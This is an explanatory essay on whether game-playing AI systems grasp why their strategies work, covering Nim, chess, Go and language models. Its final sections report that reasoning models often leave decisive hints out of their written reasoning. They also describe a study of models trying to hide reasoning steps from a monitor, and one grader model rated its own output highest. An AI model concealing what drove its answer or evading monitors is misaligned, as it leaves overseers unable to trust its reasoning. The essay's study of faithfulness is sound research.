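In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers at Columbia University and MQube Cognition had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they measured its current estimate of the opponent's type and its own likely action. The estimate of the opponent usually settled first, typically 29% of the way through the reasoning for a player who always defects and 88% for tit for tat. The model's own choice settled only at the very end. We would expect this order if the model bases its choice on its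 estimate of the opponent, but timing alone can't prove that it does.

If the model recognised tit for tat, it could predict how its opponent would respond to a defection, but it misidentified the opponent's type in almost half of the rounds against that strategy. The researchers could also decode concepts the model hadn't stated, such as exploitation and punishment, from its activations. The concept of punishment is closer to a prediction of the opponent's response, but it doesn't specify what the opponent will do or when.

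*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator trained to draw its own next move on pictures of chess puzzles. The model wasn't trained to predict the opponent's reply, yet probes could predict that reply better from the model's activations than from a description of the board and the correct first move. Probes can't show whether the model uses this information to choose its move.

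## Tests of whether a system grasps why its strategy works

A system can plan ahead, and even predict its opponent, without having identified the reason its strategy succeeds. Researchers can test for this kind of understanding in three ways:

- Finding the general rule: the system should choose well in every position the rule covers, including positions it has rarely or never met.
- Applying the rule to unfamiliar cases: its choices should stay good on larger boards and in disguised versions of the game, and should change if new rules make the old strategy wrong.
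- Giving the real reasons: when the system explains a choice, the explanation should match what actually produced it.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others. A few lines of code can apply a formula perfectly without explaining anything, and a language model can repeat a textbook explanation and then play badly. KataGo judged most groups of stones correctly but misjudged large rings, although the same rules apply to them. A network can be checked against a complete rule for good play in Nim, but not in Go, where nobody can write one down.

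### The rule that solves Nim

Nim players take turns removing as many stones as they like from a single heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 stones. We write the sizes in binary and add them without carrying, so each column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
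| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result, called the nim-sum, is 2. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which brings the nim-sum to zero.

Every move changes exactly one heap, so a move from a nim-sum of zero makes at least one column odd and the sum nonzero. If the sum isn't zero, a player can always make it zero by shrinking a heap that has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. A player who leaves a sum of zero can therefore do so again on every later turn. The empty board has a sum of zero, so this player takes the last stone.

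Someone who follows this argument can also adapt when the rules change. Suppose the player who takes the last stone now loses, and the heaps are 3, 1 and 1. Under the original rules, we would take all three stones from the large heap. Now we should take only two, which leaves three heaps of one stone and forces the opponent to take the last one. The original strategy still works until a move would leave only heaps of one stone.

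### AlphaZero-style training on Nim

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) applied AlphaZero's training method to Nim, using 50 to 100 simulations per move. The nim-sum gives the right answer in every position, so Zhou and Riis could check the network's judgement directly, as well as rate the program against its own earlier versions. The journal *Machine Learning* later published the study, and Ars Technica covered it in March 2026 in *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games*.

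| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Rating against earlier versions | How often the network knew who was winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | 90% |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Just over 60% |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | Flat after about 420 rounds of training | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the program learned to beat its earlier versions for a while, but its network evaluated positions no more accurately than chance and picked winning moves barely more often than a random player.

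The five-heap program had serious gaps too. From the starting position, it gave a 97.9% probability to the correct move, taking the whole heap of 9. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight stones from the last heap, when the only winning move is to take seven. The search failed to correct this even with more than four million simulations because, judging by the published percentages, it tried the winning move only about nine times. KataGo's search missed the danger to its rings for a similar reason.

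Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an expert plays correctly from every position that can arise. Match results mostly measure the first level. On a board with one heap of two stones and a hundred heaps of one, a champion needs to know only that it should take both stones from the larger heap, because all later moves are forced. An expert must also know what to do if, say, 57 single stones remain beside the heap of two, where the right move depends on whether the number of single stones is odd or even.

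Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause of the failure. In one, they replaced the five-heap network with a table that had a separate entry for each position. The table chose winning moves about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network, although it was no better at judging who was winning. So self-play was producing useful information about good moves that the network couldn't learn. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player could take stones only from their own heaps. Within ten rounds, the network had learned to play this version well. This comparison is less convincing, because the best strategy under the new rules is always to take one stone, which is easier to learn for many reasons besides the lack of parity.

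The evidence on Nim comes from one fairly small network on boards of up to seven heaps, so it is narrower than Ars Technica's claim that Nim belongs to a whole category of games where AlphaZero's training method fails. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove mastery impossible, and that a network better suited to Nim's symmetry might learn more efficiently. It is easier to defend Riis's comment for Queen Mary University of London that strong performance doesn't prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

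### Why parity is hard to learn from wins and losses

Each column of the nim-sum depends on parity, which is whether the number of 1s in that column is odd or even. Neural networks usually learn by improving on a partial clue. In chess, for example, an extra queen is a good sign even if we can't see the rest of the board. Parity gives no partial clues, because if we know 19 digits of a 20-digit column and the last is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of 1s is still equally likely to be odd or even.

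Learning from game results adds noise. Self-play labels a position as winning if the player went on to win, but the result also depends on later mistakes, and in Nim any mistake by the player who is winning hands the win to the opponent. Suppose whoever is winning makes such a mistake with probability $e$ on each turn. After $k$ of these turns, the result gives the original position the right label with probability

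$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-2e)^k\right).$$

With a mistake rate of 30% and five turns, the labels are correct 50.5% of the time, so they are almost worthless. At a mistake rate of 10%, they are correct 66% of the time. The program can't get the better labels it needs to improve until it already plays better.

However, noise can't be the whole explanation. In the follow-up *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) trained ordinary networks on a million perfectly labelled examples with 20 heaps of up to 15 stones. A network given only the current board found a winning move in about 8% of new positions, while one also given the previous board eventually did so in more than 99.9%.

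The previous board helps because every example started from a nim-sum of zero. Suppose the heaps are 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 3. In binary, 5 and 3 differ in the fours and twos columns, so those are the columns that now contain an odd number of ones. The network can find them by comparing the old and new sizes of that one heap, without checking the parity of the others. This reliably keeps a winning position, but only if the previous nim-sum was zero. A player relying on it would know a correct response without knowing the general rule.

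Riis also proved that a restricted kind of shallow network can't compute parity on boards of every size. This theorem doesn't explain the failures in training, because ordinary networks don't satisfy the restriction, and transformers that answer immediately are limited to the class TC⁰, which includes parity.

### Language models on Nim

Language models have an advantage at Nim because its solution has been in print since 1901. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models on heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, using the version in which the player who takes the last stone loses. Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played optimally. GPT-5 nano, the weakest, chose correctly in 95.5% of the positions where the choice mattered.

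The researchers then disguised the game. In one version, players dimmed light bulbs instead of removing stones. In another, they added stones until each heap reached a target size. The three strongest models still made almost no mistakes. GPT-5.4 played the stone-adding version perfectly, although only 76% of its reasoning summaries mentioned Nim by name.

These models can clearly apply a correct strategy to an unfamiliar description, but the experiment can't show whether they found the strategy themselves. A model may recognise Nim without naming it and recall the formula. With only 384 possible positions, it could also calculate ahead without the formula. Much larger heaps would make calculating ahead impractical, but testing discovery would require a new game whose solution isn't in the training data.

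The same three models did very badly at Connect Four, which has no comparably short formula. Each lost all ten of its games against a search program that makes mistakes, lasting about ten moves on average. AlphaZero-style training produces nearly the opposite result, with superhuman play at chess but poor play at a children's game that anyone can solve with the formula.

### A chess model that explains its moves

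*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) presents Queen, a system from Princeton University that, unlike AlphaZero, can explain why it prefers a move. Queen connects a small language model to a chess network from Leela Chess Zero. The language model can draw on the chess network's activations at every other one of its own layers, up to near the top, and it writes a recommended move, an expected line of play and an explanation in ordinary English.

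The researchers first trained the connection with questions about the board, including which pieces would attack a square after up to eight given moves. They then trained Queen on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. In seven further rounds, Queen analysed the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merged these analyses into one explanation. Stockfish filtered out results with worse lines, and Queen trained on the rest.

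Queen's final rating was 2,697 on the scale of the chess website Lichess, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730. An early version rated 1,782 with the chess network and 514 without it. An early version that kept the network but skipped the training questions also rated 514. Another model received the same rating on this scale after losing all 32 of its games, so a 514 only shows that a version was extremely weak. The language model needed the chess network's knowledge and had to learn how to read it.

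Stockfish checked the moves and lines in the explanations. A move counted as a mistake if it cut the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the prose from 1 to 5, including how accurately it used chess concepts.

| Model | Rating | First move sound in tactical puzzles | Whole line free of mistakes | Grade for use of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2,697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
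| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2,071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1,822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

GPT-5.6-Sol graded its own work along with its rivals' and gave itself the top grade for concepts, so human players need to check the prose grades. But Queen's low grade fits a weakness that Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge. If Queen describes a tactic wrongly, the merging step can carry the error into its next round of training.

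In about a quarter of the puzzles where Queen chose a sound first move, the line it gave in support contained a later mistake, so the written analysis didn't establish that the move was good. Presumably much of the judgement came directly from the chess network. The share was about a fifth for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, which had no chess network.

Queen's explanations therefore combine several sources of judgement. The chess network supplies much of the evaluation, GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the original style of reasoning, and Stockfish determined which explanations were good enough to learn from. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with templates based on Stockfish's hand-written features, the system was stronger after the same number of rounds, at 2,497 compared with 2,346. Queen's strength apparently didn't depend on learning GPT-5.6-Sol's style of reasoning.

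Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen was simply copying the chess network's top-ranked move and adding an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from the network 53.8% of the time. This rules out exact copying, but an imperfect copy would also disagree often when several moves are nearly equal. The result also doesn't show that Queen's stated reasons produced its choices. To test that, researchers could alter the chess network's activations to hide a threat that Queen gives as its reason, and see whether Queen changes its move.

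Tencent's Think in Games framework, which also trains language models to act and explain, offers even less evidence about whether they understand why their actions work. According to The Decoder's *Tencent trains AI that can explain and execute game strategies*, models learned to choose among 40 broad actions, such as defending the base, in the team game Honor of Kings. Qwen3-14B chose correctly 90.91% of the time, compared with 86.67% for the much larger DeepSeek R1. The labels came from recorded matches, half of them losses, so a "correct" action isn't necessarily the best one. In one example, a model sensibly recommended attacking a weak tower and warned about an ambush. But the reward depended only on the action, so a model could receive the full reward with any explanation.

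### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can also look for reasons in the network's activations and test whether people can learn them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that distinguish the lines it prefers from those it rejects. They counted a pattern as a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that another network improved at related positions after training on examples of it. They also removed patterns that were already common in human games.

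The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's choices as the solutions. In a study that Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call preliminary, four grandmasters, each a current or former world champion, all did better at solving puzzles after studying examples.

Only four players took part, and some of their gain may have come from getting used to an unusual type of puzzle. If the result holds up, AlphaZero has knowledge general enough to help a person in a new position, even though it can't put that knowledge into words. This counts against the view that its skill is just a collection of unrelated cases. But a grandmaster who sees several examples may work out a reason that AlphaZero doesn't represent, so the improvement is better evidence of what people can learn from its moves than of what AlphaZero understands.

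### Whether written reasoning shows what caused the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An explanation can describe a valid method and still be unfaithful if the model used a different one. The 2025 Anthropic research that traced rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

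That model explained its answer afterwards, whereas reasoning models write before they answer, so the text can influence the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this reasoning by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

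This is strong evidence that written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence. It is weaker evidence that this happens when a model works through a hard problem, because a model can follow a hint with almost no computation and without writing anything. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When they made a hidden task hard enough that models had to write out steps to complete it, the models struggled to hide those steps from a monitor without substantial help.

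For games, this means that a model's written calculation for a long plan is more trustworthy than its short justification for a familiar move. Even when the model needs a written step to reach its answer, the step may not mean what it appears to mean, since models sometimes do well on planning tasks after training on wrong or irrelevant intermediate text. The most direct check, as with forecasts of an opponent, is to change a stated reason and see whether the model's choice changes accordingly.

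### People who win without being able to explain

Defenders of learned systems can reply that people fail the same test. Strong players often choose a move because it looks right, then find reasons for it. A player quoted in MIT Technology Review's *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think* describes learning from Go programs as developing "a gut feeling". People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. They missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

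The reply is right that a player can be skilled, and perhaps understand a good deal, without being able to explain anything, so AlphaZero's inability to talk doesn't show that it lacks understanding. But the reply doesn't account for the failures on Nim or on KataGo's rings, because there the networks misjudged the positions themselves, and a Go player doesn't need to be able to describe the danger to a ring in order to save it.

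A faithful explanation also lets us predict what a system will do in cases nobody has tested. If someone plays Nim by computing the nim-sum, we can expect them to handle 50 heaps as well as five, apart from slips in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 doesn't let us predict how it will handle longer sums, because its errors would depend on the estimate and the last digit it actually computes, which the explanation leaves out.
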